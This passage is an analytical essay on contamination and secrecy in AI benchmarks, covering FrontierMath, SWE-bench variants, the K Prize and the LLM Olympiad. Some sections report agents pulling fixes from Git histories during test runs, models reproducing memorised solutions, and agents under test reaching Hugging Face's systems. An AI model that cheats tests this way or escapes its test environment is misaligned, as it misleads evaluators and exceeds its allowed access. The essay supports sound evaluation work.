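The drawback is that a model can reach the right answer without doing the intended mathematics. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that models solved two problems by Jay Pantone, who works in analytic combinatorics, with numerical shortcuts he had not intended. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes an OpenAI model that seems to have found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the work. Epoch allows models to look up papers, but the preprint made the problem easier than its author intended.

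In *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, the author suspects that many problems with numerical answers follow familiar patterns. The evidence is that o3-mini, a small OpenAI model, solved 32 per cent of FrontierMath with tools but did worse on competition problems that require proofs than the author had done in ninth grade.

### What OpenAI paid for and when people learned of it

OpenAI commissioned the 300 problems and owns them, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Epoch may test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems or answers to anyone else, so OpenAI's rivals don't have access to them.

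The public learned this in stages. The first versions of the FrontierMath paper did not mention OpenAI. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced a new model, o3, and claimed it had solved more than 25 per cent of FrontierMath. Most rival models scored around 2 per cent, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3*. A new version of the paper, released the same day as the announcement, thanked OpenAI for its support. Epoch did not explain what OpenAI owned or could see until January 2025, after the LessWrong post had raised the matter.

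Many of the mathematicians had not known who was paying. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied under the post that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funder and its access to the data. Epoch AI gives a slightly different account, saying the contract did not stop it from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Both accounts can be true if Epoch could mention a sponsor but not name it. In that case, it could have told every contributor about the sponsor, but Besiroglu admits it told only some. Epoch apologised and promised to disclose funding and data access from the start in future.

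### A verbal agreement not to train

Besiroglu wrote that OpenAI had verbally agreed with Epoch not to use the problems and solutions to train models. OpenAI staff said they had not trained on FrontierMath or data derived from it, and had not used it to guide the development of o3 or its predecessor o1.

Critics commenting on the LessWrong post asked for the agreement in writing. One contributor doubted that this would help, because outsiders could not check whether OpenAI kept its word and because developers often train on data without noticing. Another commenter thought that a written promise would at least create a legal risk for OpenAI if a whistleblower revealed a breach.

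Other critics worried that a developer could keep a promise not to train on the problems but still test many versions of a model on them and keep the best one. Suppose it compares ten equally good versions, each able to solve 25 per cent of such problems, on a set of 300. The standard error of each score is √(0.25 × 0.75/300), or 2.5 points. The highest of ten independent scores is on average about 1.5 standard errors above the true value, so the winning version would look nearly 4 points better than it is. The real effect would be smaller, because all ten versions face the same problems and their errors would be correlated. Some commenters were less concerned about an inflated score than about how quickly OpenAI could now find out which changes made its models better at mathematics.

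Defenders answered that OpenAI had received the problems only shortly before it announced o3, and that it could have made its own practice set anyway. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed the o3 score was genuine and that OpenAI had no incentive to lie about its internal results, but he said Epoch could not vouch for the score until it had run its own test. The argument about incentives is weak because a company gains from a record score on the day it announces a model, even though its researchers may well want an honest measurement.

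In Epoch's own results, published in April 2025, o3 scored about 10 per cent. TechRepublic points out that the December model was a prerelease version. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* adds that OpenAI may have used better tools or more computing power, or may have tested a different set of 180 problems rather than Epoch's 290. Any of these differences could account for much of the gap, so the gap is not good evidence that OpenAI trained on the answers.

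### The withheld problems

Besiroglu's reply described a set of problems that OpenAI had never seen. Glazer said at about the same time that Epoch was still developing this set. Epoch's official statement described a set of 50 problems that was not yet final, and said OpenAI would get the problem statements but not the solutions. Epoch therefore had no withheld set for checking o3's score when OpenAI announced it.

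By the time Epoch tested GPT-5.4 in 2026, access to the private problems stood as follows.

| Part of the test | Private problems | Statements OpenAI has | Solutions OpenAI has | Solutions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 290 | 290 | 237 | 53 |
| Tier 4 | 48 | 28 | 28 | 20 |

Only the 20 problems in Tier 4 are fully held out. OpenAI has the text of the other 53 held-out problems, so it could pay mathematicians to solve them. Epoch gives these numbers in its posts but doesn't say how it chose which problems to withhold. Unless it chose them at random, the withheld problems may be easier or harder than the rest.

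Epoch AI has reported how three OpenAI models did on each part. The GPT-5 Pro figures come from its *FrontierMath Tier 4* and count a problem as solved if the model got it right in either of two runs. A positive difference means the model did better on problems whose solutions OpenAI has.

| Model and tier | Solutions seen | Solutions withheld | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
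| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) | −14 (−36 to 8) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | −32 (−58 to −6) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) | −30 (−57 to −3) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 | 10 (−4 to 25) |

The intervals come from the usual formula for the standard error of a difference, √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂), which is rough for samples this small. Epoch AI calls neither of the GPT-5.4 Pro differences statistically significant. The Tier 4 difference is also not significant under Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples better. If the two parts were equally hard, a split this uneven would occur about 7 per cent of the time. For GPT-5.2 Pro the figure is about 3 per cent.

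Epoch AI correctly concluded that the GPT-5.2 Pro result showed no evidence of overfitting, but the result doesn't rule it out. All three models did better on the withheld Tier 4 problems, which suggests that those problems are easier. If models would normally score 30 points higher on them, a leak that added 15 points to the seen problems would still leave the withheld scores higher. Epoch could check this by running a rival company's model on both parts, since that company has never had the solutions. If the rival's model showed the same gap, difficulty would explain it.

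The withheld part is also too small for a tester to detect a modest leak. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, a tester has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap between scores on seen and withheld problems if the gap is about 2.8 standard errors wide. With scores near 50 per cent, the standard error in Tiers 1–3 is √(0.25/237 + 0.25/53), or 7.6 points, so the gap would have to be about 21 points. In Tier 4 it would have to be about 41. The largest drop in the GSM1k study was 8 points. Epoch could not detect a gap of that size just by adding new problems and withholding their solutions, however many it added, because chance error from the 237 seen problems alone puts the smallest detectable gap at 9 points. It would need about 1,200 problems, with half of them withheld.

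### A blind run of a Google system

OpenAI's rivals have never owned FrontierMath, but their servers receive its questions during testing, as happened with GSM1k. To protect the data, Epoch tested one Chinese model, DeepSeek-V3.2, on another company's servers. Those servers failed so often that Epoch scored the model on a random sample of 100 problems from Tiers 1–3.

In May 2026, Google DeepMind's *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn et al., 2026) reported a test of a system in which several AI agents, most of them based on Gemini 3.1 Pro, divide up a mathematical project, search the literature, write code and review each other's work. As a partial safeguard, Epoch's staff typed the Tier 4 problems into the system's interface and collected the answers. The developers did not see the problems or watch the workspaces during the evaluation.

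The system solved 23 of the 48 problems, or 48 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 34 to 62 per cent. That was the highest score on Tier 4 at the time. It solved three problems that no earlier system had solved, but missed two that others had.

This arrangement stopped the developers from helping the system when it got stuck, adjusting it halfway through or choosing the better of two answers. But Epoch entered the problems into a system that Google runs, so Google still received them. Anyone relying on the score has to trust that nobody at Google read the stored workspaces or used them for training. Either would affect the next system's score more than this one's. Removing the need for that trust would require hardware that hides the problems from the developer.

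The comparison with other models was also unfair, even though the test was blind. Gemini 3.1 Pro by itself scored 19 per cent under Epoch's usual token limit, while the co-mathematician had its own tools, no token limit and up to 48 hours per problem. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that it probably cost more to run than earlier systems. They had also developed it with an internal test of 100 unpublished research problems whose answers a program can check. Such practice sets are easy to build because FrontierMath's format is public.

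### Errors in a secret test

Epoch says that expert mathematicians vetted the problems, but the vetting missed many mistakes. In May 2026, Epoch announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that it believed most of the flags were right. In June it released a new version that corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which together made up 42 per cent of the original 350. Tier 4 shrank from 50 problems to 43. *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary by the news aggregator Backlist, reports that scores rose and the ranking of models stayed broadly similar.

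Secrecy probably delayed the discovery of errors in FrontierMath. Anyone who reads a public test can report a mistake, but very few people could read this one, and most of them had promised not to discuss it. Two faulty Tier 4 problems were found in January 2026 only because Epoch was testing GPT-5.2 Pro on them, and the model deserved credit for both.

The test's difficulty also hid errors. When models failed nearly every problem, one more wrong answer gave nobody a reason to check the answer key. Errors became easier to spot once several strong models agreed on an answer that differed from the key. Publishing problems doesn't guarantee that errors are caught, since one of the public example problems also contained an error, which Epoch fixed in the same month. Epoch had been marking several models wrong for correctly answering the question as printed. Still, with an error rate this high,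 an outside check of even a small random sample would have revealed the errors much earlier.

The wrong answers may still help show whether a model has memorised the answer key, because a model that solved the problem correctly would not repeat the key's mistake. Epoch could search its old logs for the faulty problems whose solutions OpenAI had, and compare how often OpenAI's models and other companies' models gave the key's wrong answer.

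### GPT-6 Astra on the corrected Tier 4

When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best score was about 5 per cent. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the corrected version, the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. Astra then solved the one remaining problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that it can no longer be used to distinguish between the best models.

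OpenAI's copy of the solutions cannot explain this score. Two of the 43 problems are public, and a score of 97.6 per cent means Astra solved 40 of the 41 private ones. Epoch removed seven private problems in June. Even if all seven came from the 20 whose solutions it had withheld from OpenAI, 13 of those 20 remained, and Astra must have solved at least 12 of them. This assumes that Epoch has not given OpenAI more solutions since.

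It does not rule out every other route. Epoch had already run several OpenAI models on the withheld problems, including GPT-5.2 Pro through the ChatGPT website, so the problem statements had reached OpenAI's servers many times. There is no public evidence that OpenAI collected them. OpenAI also had 28 Tier 4 problems with full solutions as examples, and a published paper may contain the main step of a solution, as the 2011 preprint did. A score this close to 100 per cent is strong evidence that Astra can answer questions of this type, but weaker evidence of how it would do on mathematics that nobody has turned into a question with a known answer.

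### Open problems, which have no answer to leak

Epoch AI has since built tests from problems that no mathematician has solved. Its *About FrontierMath* describes one limited to problems whose solutions a computer can verify, for instance by checking that a proposed object has the required properties. Most open problems require a proof of a general statement, so they don't fit this format.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gets around this by using Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The test has 68 conjectures from a website about the questions of Paul Erdős, a prolific twentieth-century mathematician. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs the website. All 68 conjectures were unsolved in August 2026. A model has to either prove or disprove each one.

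The model works without internet access but has an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. A separate program then checks the model's proof in an isolated environment. It rejects proofs that change the statement, redefine its terms or add assumptions, which are all ways to cheat. Because the conjectures and the harness are public, outsiders can look for errors in them, which they could not do with the original FrontierMath.

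Five models had one attempt at each of 68 conjectures, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. GPT-6 Astra settled two, or 3 per cent, and the other four models settled none. The harness had counted Astra's spending at an older model's prices, which gave Astra nearly twice the intended budget, so Adamczewski and Bloom did not count a third solution that cost $405. Astra brought its total to five in further attempts with larger budgets and varied settings. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000.

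No model could have memorised a published proof of these conjectures, because none existed. A model can still draw on partial results, and Adamczewski and Bloom accept that a solution may mostly recombine known ideas. A developer could also have found a proof privately and not announced it. Once someone publishes a proof, it may enter the training data of later models. Adamczewski and Bloom suggest dropping conjectures solved before a model's training data end and comparing all models on the rest. Each removal makes the test smaller and probably harder, because the easier conjectures are likely to be solved first.

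This protection makes the test a much narrower sample of mathematics. Bloom chose the conjectures from 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty, and he describes the choice as personal and biased towards his and Erdős's favourite topics. Seven of them concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers where no two pairs have the same sum. Each conjecture also had to be expressible using Lean's mathematical library. A model may find a correct argument and still fail because the library lacks a standard result that the proof needs. The test gives no credit for showing that a conjecture would imply a famous unsolved one, although mathematicians often value such results.

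Using only open problems also excludes everything that people or earlier AI systems have solved. Most working mathematics is easier than the problems that remain. The same model scored 97.6 per cent on Tier 4 and 3 per cent on this test, and neither test measures well how it does on problems of intermediate difficulty. Four of the five models scored zero, so the test cannot rank those four against each other.

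## Programming tests collected after the models are frozen

An unsolved mathematical problem has no answer to leak, but it may stay unsolved for decades. Software gives test makers a steadier supply of fresh problems, because programmers fix faults in public code every day and each fix is dated. An organiser can therefore collect the finished AI systems first and then take test items only from faults fixed later, so none of the systems can have seen those fixes in training.

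Tests of this kind usually copy the format of SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark drawn from GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. A user reports a fault or requests a feature in a post called an *issue*, and a programmer later changes the code to resolve it. The system under test gets the issue and the code from before that change, and must write its own change. The benchmark then runs two groups of hidden tests. Those that failed before the programmer's change and passed after it check whether the system has resolved the issue. Those that passed both before and after check whether it has broken anything else. The system solves the item only if every test passes.

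### The K Prize

In December 2024, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software companies Databricks and Perplexity, offered a million dollars to the first open-source system to solve more than 90 per cent of a contamination-free version of SWE-bench. In *Konwinski Prize*, Konwinski (2024) wrote that he distrusted the original because its test set was public, so anyone on the leaderboard could have trained on it, and because most models train on the GitHub projects it draws on.

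The contest, known as the K Prize, ran on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions. Submissions closed on 12 March 2025 with 616 teams. Konwinski (2025) explained in *K Prize round one closed; what's next* that the organisers started collecting test items only after submissions closed and accepted no new entries during collection. The winner, Eduardo Rocha de Andrade, received $50,000 for solving 7.5 per cent of the problems, according to Digital Watch's *New benchmark exposes limits of current AI tools*. Konwinski was already preparing the next phase when the first closed, but 7.5 per cent remains the only widely reported result.

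Most of the protection came from collecting the items after the deadline. Because the items didn't exist before then, no custodian could leak them early and no team could tune its system on them. *SWE-PRBench* (2026), a test of how well AI models review code, recommends testing each model only on changes that programmers merged after its training data end. This is easier because it needs no contest or deadline, but the tester has to trust the date the model's developer gives.

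Freezing the entries does not stop a system from looking up answers during the test. By the time the K Prize organisers ran the entries, the fixes were on GitHub, and any entry with an internet connection could have found them. Semafor's *Databricks co-founder offers $1 million prize to solve AI coding problems* reports that Kaggle would supply computing to small developers. Konwinski did not give the computing limits or the rule on internet access in either of his two announcements.

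The method also narrows the range of items. The organisers planned to name the winners on 11 June, so they could use only fixes that programmers finished within a period of about three months. If the issues had to be new too, the test left out every fault that took longer than that to fix. A contestant could file an easy issue after the deadline and fix it, hoping the organisers would include it in the test. Organisers can make this harder by keeping their list of projects secret until they have finished collecting.

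### Why 7.5 per cent does not measure contamination

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 SWE-bench items that OpenAI selected with the help of software engineers in 2024. The best score on it was 74.9 per cent in about August 2025, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The K Prize winner scored 67 points lower, but contamination may not explain the whole gap, because at least three other things differed.

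The first difference is in the models. The K Prize accepted only open models, and Digital Watch describes the contest as aimed at smaller ones. In September 2025, *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) tested commercial and open models on the same programming items. The best commercial model solved 43.6 per cent, while two open models solved 27.7 and 16.2 per cent. The K Prize entries were also about five months older than the August record on Verified.

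Computing limits can affect scores just as much. Deng and colleagues ran some models twice on the same items, the second time with a spending limit of two dollars per attempt. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 solved 42.7 per cent of the items in the main runs and 17.6 per cent under the limit.

The items differed too. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes how 93 developers checked that set, with three reading each item to check that the issue was clear and the tests were fair. OpenAI kept 500 of the 1,699 items the developers reviewed. Konwinski's team adapted SWE-bench's original collection software, and his launch post mentions no comparable review. Unclear issues and unfair tests would lower the score of a system that had never seen a leaked answer.

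To isolate the effect of contamination, someone would have to run the winning entry on older issues from the same projects, with the same collection rules and limits. If it solved a hypothetical 12 per cent of those, contamination could explain 4 or 5 points of the gap, and the other 62 or so would come from differences in the models, the computing and the choice of items. The K Prize was a sound way to keep answers out of training data, but its published result doesn't include this comparison.

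### Memorised fixes in SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI supplied much better evidence of contamination in February 2026, when it stopped reporting scores on Verified and advised other developers to do the same. It used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every item over 15 turns. GPT-5 could see the real fix and change its approach as it went. Because GPT-5 might have revealed the answer, a second model checked the apparent successes.

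All three models reproduced details of some items. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced an item's text and the exact code change when given little more than the item's ID. OpenAI published examples but did not publish the number of affected items or an estimate of how much they raised any model's score.

One example does connect memory to the score. GPT-5.2 solved 31 items that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The hidden tests for one of them required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue did not specify, so programming skill alone would not have supplied the name. The model's written reasoning included a parameter of that name and roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

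OpenAI had at least six engineers examine each of the 138 items that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them. In 35.5 per cent of the items, the tests required details of one particular solution, and in 18.8 per cent they checked for features that the description left out. The faulty items number about 82, or 16 per cent of the whole benchmark, whereas Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5 to 10 per cent.

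If no system could pass those 82 items honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84 per cent. The best score by then was 80.9 per cent. This close to the limit, a model that had memorized a few fixes could easily outscore one that was better at programming.

### SWE-bench Pro and its three parts

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Scale AI, the company behind GSM1k, had released it in September 2025. All its items come from past changes to software, so it relies on restricted access rather than timing to limit contamination. Scale AI takes at most about 100 items from any one project, so that a system can't do well just by knowing that project.

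| Part | Items | Projects | Where the code comes from | What Scale AI publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 | Public projects with copyleft licences | Items and scores |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 | Other public projects with copyleft licences | Neither |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 | Private code bought from start-ups | Scores only |

A *copyleft* licence requires anyone who distributes software built on the code to share it on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expect this to discourage companies from training on such code, though it doesn't physically prevent them from doing so. When OpenAI repeated its questioning on Pro, it found some contamination, though less often than on Verified, and no model reproduced a whole fix.

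Scale AI keeps the held-out part's selection of items and rewritten descriptions private, but the underlying code and fixes are on GitHub. Comparing scores on the public and held-out parts can therefore show whether a developer has overfitted the 731 published items, but not whether a model has learned fixes from GitHub in general, since that would raise both scores. Deng and colleagues published no scores for the held-out part.

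They did publish scores for the commercial part, whose fixes have never been public. The table compares them with scores on the public part, in per cent. The last column is the public score under the two-dollar limit minus the commercial score.

| Model | Public, main runs | Public, $2 limit | Commercial | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | 41.8 | 25.9 | 15.7 | 10.2 |
| GPT-5, medium effort | – | 23.3 | 14.9 | 8.4 |
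| Claude Opus 4.1 | – | 22.7 | 17.8 | 4.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42.7 | 17.6 | 9.1 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | – | 13.5 | 10.1 | 3.4 |
| GPT-4o | – | 4.9 | 3.6 | 1.3 |

Deng and colleagues don't state whether the two-dollar limit applied to the commercial runs. Claude Sonnet 4's score fell by 8.5 points on private code if the limit applied, and by nearly 34 if it didn't.

Even the smaller differences needn't come from contamination. Deng and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of navigating company code. A start-up's program may follow business rules that appear in no public documentation, and a model may know how a popular open-source project is organised without having memorised any fix.

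The scores depend heavily on which projects happen to be chosen. On some of the public projects every model solved fewer than 10 per cent of the items, while on others some models solved more than half. Suppose a model's success rate varies between projects with a standard deviation of 15 points. With 11 projects in one part and 18 in the other, the standard error of the difference is 15 × √(1/11 + 1/18), or 5.7 points. Two equally difficult kinds of code could then easily produce a gap of 10 points, and adding more items from the same projects would hardly reduce this error. Scale AI could learn more by timing engineers on a sample from each part, as it did for GSM1k, and by publishing the held-out scores.

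### OpenAI withdraws its recommendation

In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Pro as well, this time because of faulty items rather than contamination. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the public part had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. Some of this rise probably comes from more generous settings. The 23.3 per cent figure equals GPT-5's score at medium effort under the two-dollar limit, while the best model in the main runs already scored 43.6 per cent.

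An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious items. AI agents then examined them in detail under a researcher's supervision, and five engineers reviewed each one separately. The supervised agents judged 200 items broken (27 per cent of the public part), and the engineers judged 249 broken (34 per cent). Some had tests that were too strict, and others had descriptions that omitted a requirement or misled the system. Fewer had tests so lax that an incomplete fix would pass.

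These numbers are hard to reconcile. A score of 80.3 per cent means that the model passed 587 of the 731 items. If 200 items were broken, only 531 were sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. The agents blamed lax tests for about 30 of the broken items, so the model passed at least 26 whose faults should have made them harder. The same calculation with the engineers' figures gives 36. The model may have guessed the missing requirement from the surrounding code, remembered the real fix, or found it during the run. OpenAI doesn't distinguish between these possibilities in its post, though the records of those runs might show what happened.

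Faults are harder to find in a secret test, as FrontierMath showed. Nobody has published a similar check of Pro's held-out or commercial parts, which were made by the same process.

### Answers found during a run

Programming tests are unusually prone to acquired contamination because most projects use Git, a program that keeps a history of changes to the code. If an organiser copies a project and sets its files back to an earlier date, the history may still contain later changes. An AI agent that inspects the history, as programmers routinely do, can find the fix it is supposed to write.

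This happened on SWE-bench, according to guidance that CAISI, a centre within NIST, published in late 2025. The SWE-bench project had put the logs of leaderboard entries online, so the public could later work out how much the loophole had affected the scores. The problem has also come up on the newer test, SWE-bench Pro. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on an AI model for science, says the model's developers altered the test's official software environment to stop agents getting answers from the Git logs.

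CAISI recommends that organisers delete these histories and any other files that reveal a solution. It now runs its own programming tests without internet access. In its earlier runs, agents had used the internet mostly to install software packages, so cutting the connection puts them at a disadvantage unless the organiser installs the packages in advance. CAISI had also been running Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without, and discovered the difference only by reading their logs. Two published scores on the same 500 items could therefore come from quite different test conditions.

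Deleting files won't prevent every shortcut, so CAISI also reviews the *transcripts*, the full records of what the agents did. Several AI models read each transcript and flag suspicious behaviour, and people check the flagged cases. The reviewing models did better when CAISI gave them the intended solution and examples of acceptable and unacceptable conduct. CAISI started with reviewing models that flagged too much, because people can dismiss false alarms but never see the cases the models miss. It also advises evaluators to state the rules clearly in the instructions and to fail any attempt that breaks them.

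Organisers can also leave clues in the test data without noticing. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) describes several such accidents on Kaggle. In a contest to detect artificial signals in radio-telescope data, the organisers processed the files in order of the correct answer, so contestants could work out the answers from the files' timestamps. In another, the organisers shuffled two groups of data with the same random seed, and teams raised their scores by applying the order of one group to the other.

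A harness also has to confine the system to the test environment. OpenAI reported in August 2026 that agents it was testing had reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July.

### The LLM Olympiad

Sculley and colleagues conclude from such cases that evaluators should treat any test as leaked once someone has posted it online or sent it to a model, and should repeat the procedure with new items each time. Nobody could then reproduce an old score exactly, but they accept this in exchange for scores they can trust. Most of them work at Kaggle, which runs contests of this kind, so they have a stake in the proposal.

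*LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, March 2026) turns a similar idea into a set of rules. An open call brings in tasks, and a small committee selects them and publishes a hash of the encrypted collection as a commitment. Entrants know the rules and budgets but not the types of task, and they submit their systems before the committee reveals any of the tasks. The organisers run every entry in the same harness and rerun them all if they have to correct a scoring error. Afterwards they publish the tasks, the scoring code and the harness.

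Cruz and Aji argue that sealed tasks and a common harness each leave a gap if used alone. Without a common harness, teams can choose settings that raise their scores on sealed tasks. The two-dollar limit on SWE-bench Pro shows how much settings can matter, and CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* documents the hardware behind its results because computing infrastructure may change coding scores. A common harness without sealed tasks doesn't help with contamination, since a model that has memorised a fix from Verified can reproduce it in any harness.

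To argue for freezing, they cite a study of Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes, which found that developers had tested up to 27 private versions of a model before releasing one. A freeze can't stop a team from building 27 versions and entering the one that did best on older tests. But luck on the older tests doesn't carry over to the sealed test, so this selection shouldn't inflate the new score. It would if the team could enter all 27 and advertise the best result, so the rules need to limit each team to one entry, as Cruz and Aji's plan does.

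Publishing the tasks afterwards lets outsiders look for faulty items. The tasks are then no longer held out, so the organisers have to find new ones for the next event.

Cruz and Aji are right that no single measure is enough, but the four together may not be enough either. Their sealed tasks exist before the deadline, so a committee member could leak them. The K Prize avoided that risk by collecting items after the freeze, and its organisers ran all the entries on one platform. Its score of 7.5 per cent is still hard to interpret without a matching score on older issues. A sealed test can also contain faulty items, and a handful of surprise tasks may be too few to measure any particular ability well. Cruz and Aji acknowledge that the choice of tasks could decide the ranking, and that they have not yet tried out their protocol.

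Commercial models are the hardest to include in these tests because they usually run on their developers' servers, and the organisers have to trust that the version there stays the same. Cruz and Aji propose reporting these results separately, as less certain than those for models the organisers run themselves. The K Prize admitted only open models, which made the freeze enforceable but kept out the strongest systems of the time.

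## Power-system and physics tests generated from secret seeds

A test built from newly fixed software faults depends on programmers to supply the faults, but in subjects where a computer can calculate the right answer, a program can write as many new items as the organiser wants. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) describes such a test for AI agents in electrical engineering, with 41 *families*, or types of task, such as setting a protective relay, scheduling generators or finding the faulty section of a power line. Trashchenkov published one example from each family, the program that generates further examples, and the programs that solve and mark them. Whoever runs a round of the test keeps only the seed secret.

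### From a public case to a hidden one

One family asks how much current would flow in a short circuit, which engineers need to know when they choose a circuit breaker. The public case gives the network's voltage (10.5 kilovolts), a reference power (100 megavolt-amperes), a factor of 1.1 that allows for the network running above its nominal voltage, and a list of impedances, which measure how strongly each part of the network opposes the current. If the impedances add up to Z, as a fraction of a reference value, the largest current in kiloamperes is

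I = 1.1 × 100/(√3 × 10.5 × Z) = 6.05/Z.

Suppose Z is 0.20 in the public case, so the answer is 30.2 kiloamperes. To make a hidden case, the generator takes the public case and draws new numbers with the private seed. If Z becomes 0.23, the answer falls to 26.3. The *evaluator*, the marking program, calculates the current from the new numbers and accepts answers within 0.1 per cent, so an agent that gives the memorised answer of 30.2 fails.

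The generator keeps a new case only if it passes three checks. The *reference solver*, a program that works out the model answer, must be able to solve it. The evaluator must find the solution *feasible*, meaning it breaks none of the task's hard limits. Finally, no small change to the solution may raise its score. This last check matters for tasks such as finding the cheapest schedule for a set of power generators, because the agent's score depends on how close it comes to the reference solution. The check can't detect a much better solution that looks quite different, and Trashchenkov does not claim to have proved that every reference is the best possible.

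If a case fails a check, the generator draws again by a fixed rule. The same seed therefore always produces the same accepted case, and an auditor who later receives the seed can reproduce the whole round. The checks also narrow the range of test cases by excluding any that the author's solver can't solve. A count of rejected draws would show how much.

To test whether the generator works reliably, Trashchenkov drew eight variants of each family and gave all 328 to the reference solver, which solved every one. In 40 families the eight variants were all different. The remaining family, about finding a faulty section, gave only four distinct cases because a small network has few places for a fault. In the other families, the redrawn quantities typically varied by about a fifth of their average value, so the hidden cases have new answers but stay fairly close to the public ones.

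### Public and held-out scores

In June 2026, Trashchenkov ran three agents once on each public case and once on one hidden case per family. A score of 1 means the agent matched the reference solution, and an infeasible answer scores 0.

| Agent and its model | Public cases feasible | Public average | Held-out cases feasible | Held-out average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 40 of 41 | 0.973 | 41 of 41 | 0.995 |
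| Cursor, Composer 2.5 | 40 of 41 | 0.973 | 41 of 41 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 39 of 41 | 0.951 | 40 of 41 | 0.973 |

All three agents did slightly better on the hidden cases than on the public ones, the opposite of what should happen if they had memorised the public cases. The differences are only 2 or 3 points, and a single task is worth 2.4. Most of the difference comes from one public case that all three agents failed, which asks for a schedule for electric cars that feed power back into the grid. Trashchenkov checked the task and attributed the failures to a real gap in the agents' ability. But Codex and Cursor passed every hidden case, including a version of this one with new numbers. Either the new numbers were easier or the agents were luckier the second time, and one case per family isn't enough to tell which. Without that family, Codex and Cursor each average above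 0.99 on both sets.

These scores don't rule out contamination either, because they are too close to the maximum. An agent that can solve 40 of the 41 public cases without a leak could gain only one more from having one. Weaker models would provide a better test, but Trashchenkov tested four of them only on the public cases, with averages between 0.44 and 0.93 in two harnesses.

Even for those models, one case per family would be too few. If a model solves 70 per cent of the cases, the difference between its two scores has a standard error of √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3/41), or 10 points, so the test would be likely to detect only gaps of about 28 points or more. With eight cases per family, the smallest gap it would be likely to detect would be about 10 points, or somewhat more because cases from the same family resemble each other.

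There may also have been no contamination to detect yet, because the benchmark was new and its public cases had hardly had time to enter training data. Trashchenkov makes the same point and expects the generator to prove useful later, as the public cases age.

### A mistake shared by the solver and the evaluator

In one hidden case about a faulty power line, all three agents named the same section. Their answer matched the line's indicator readings and the customers' complaints. The evaluator marked all three wrong and accepted only a different section, which contradicted the readings.

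The cause was an off-by-one error. For example, a line might run from a substation through points A, B and C, each with an indicator that trips when a fault current passes through it. The current flows from the substation only as far as the fault, so a fault between A and B trips the indicator at A but not the one at B. The evaluator counted the far end of the faulty section as part of the current's path, so in its model B tripped too. When only A had tripped, it placed the fault between the substation and A, where a fault would not have tripped any of the indicators.

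The benchmark's own checks could not have caught this mistake. They compare the reference solver with the evaluator, and Trashchenkov had derived both from the same function, so both contained the mistake and their results matched. The test of 328 variants likewise shows only that two programs by one author are consistent, not that either is correct. Codex and Cursor passed every hidden case, so the scores in the table must come from after the correction or from another round.

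Trashchenkov recommends treating any unanimous failure as a likely defect in the test until someone has inspected it. This is a good rule when such failures are rare, but on a hard test, strong agents will often all fail because the problems are difficult, as Trashchenkov acknowledges. The rule also misses defects when the agents share the evaluator's misconception and all get full marks, which could easily happen if the evaluator and the models learned from the same textbook.

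When one person writes both the questions and the answer key, a mistake can do more damage if a program generates the questions. If the pharmacist in the first section wrote her questions by hand, a mistake would usually spoil only one of them, but if a program generated them from a wrong dose formula, every dose question would have a wrong answer, and generating more would not help. The remedy is for someone else to write a second solver from the published standard, without looking at the first, and then compare the two on thousands of generated cases. A computer can do this comparison quickly, whereas FrontierMath's reviewers had to recheck their problems one at a time. Trashchenkov has checked three families, including the short-circuit family, against answers worked out by hand from the formulas. The other 38 still need such a check.

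### How long the seed must be

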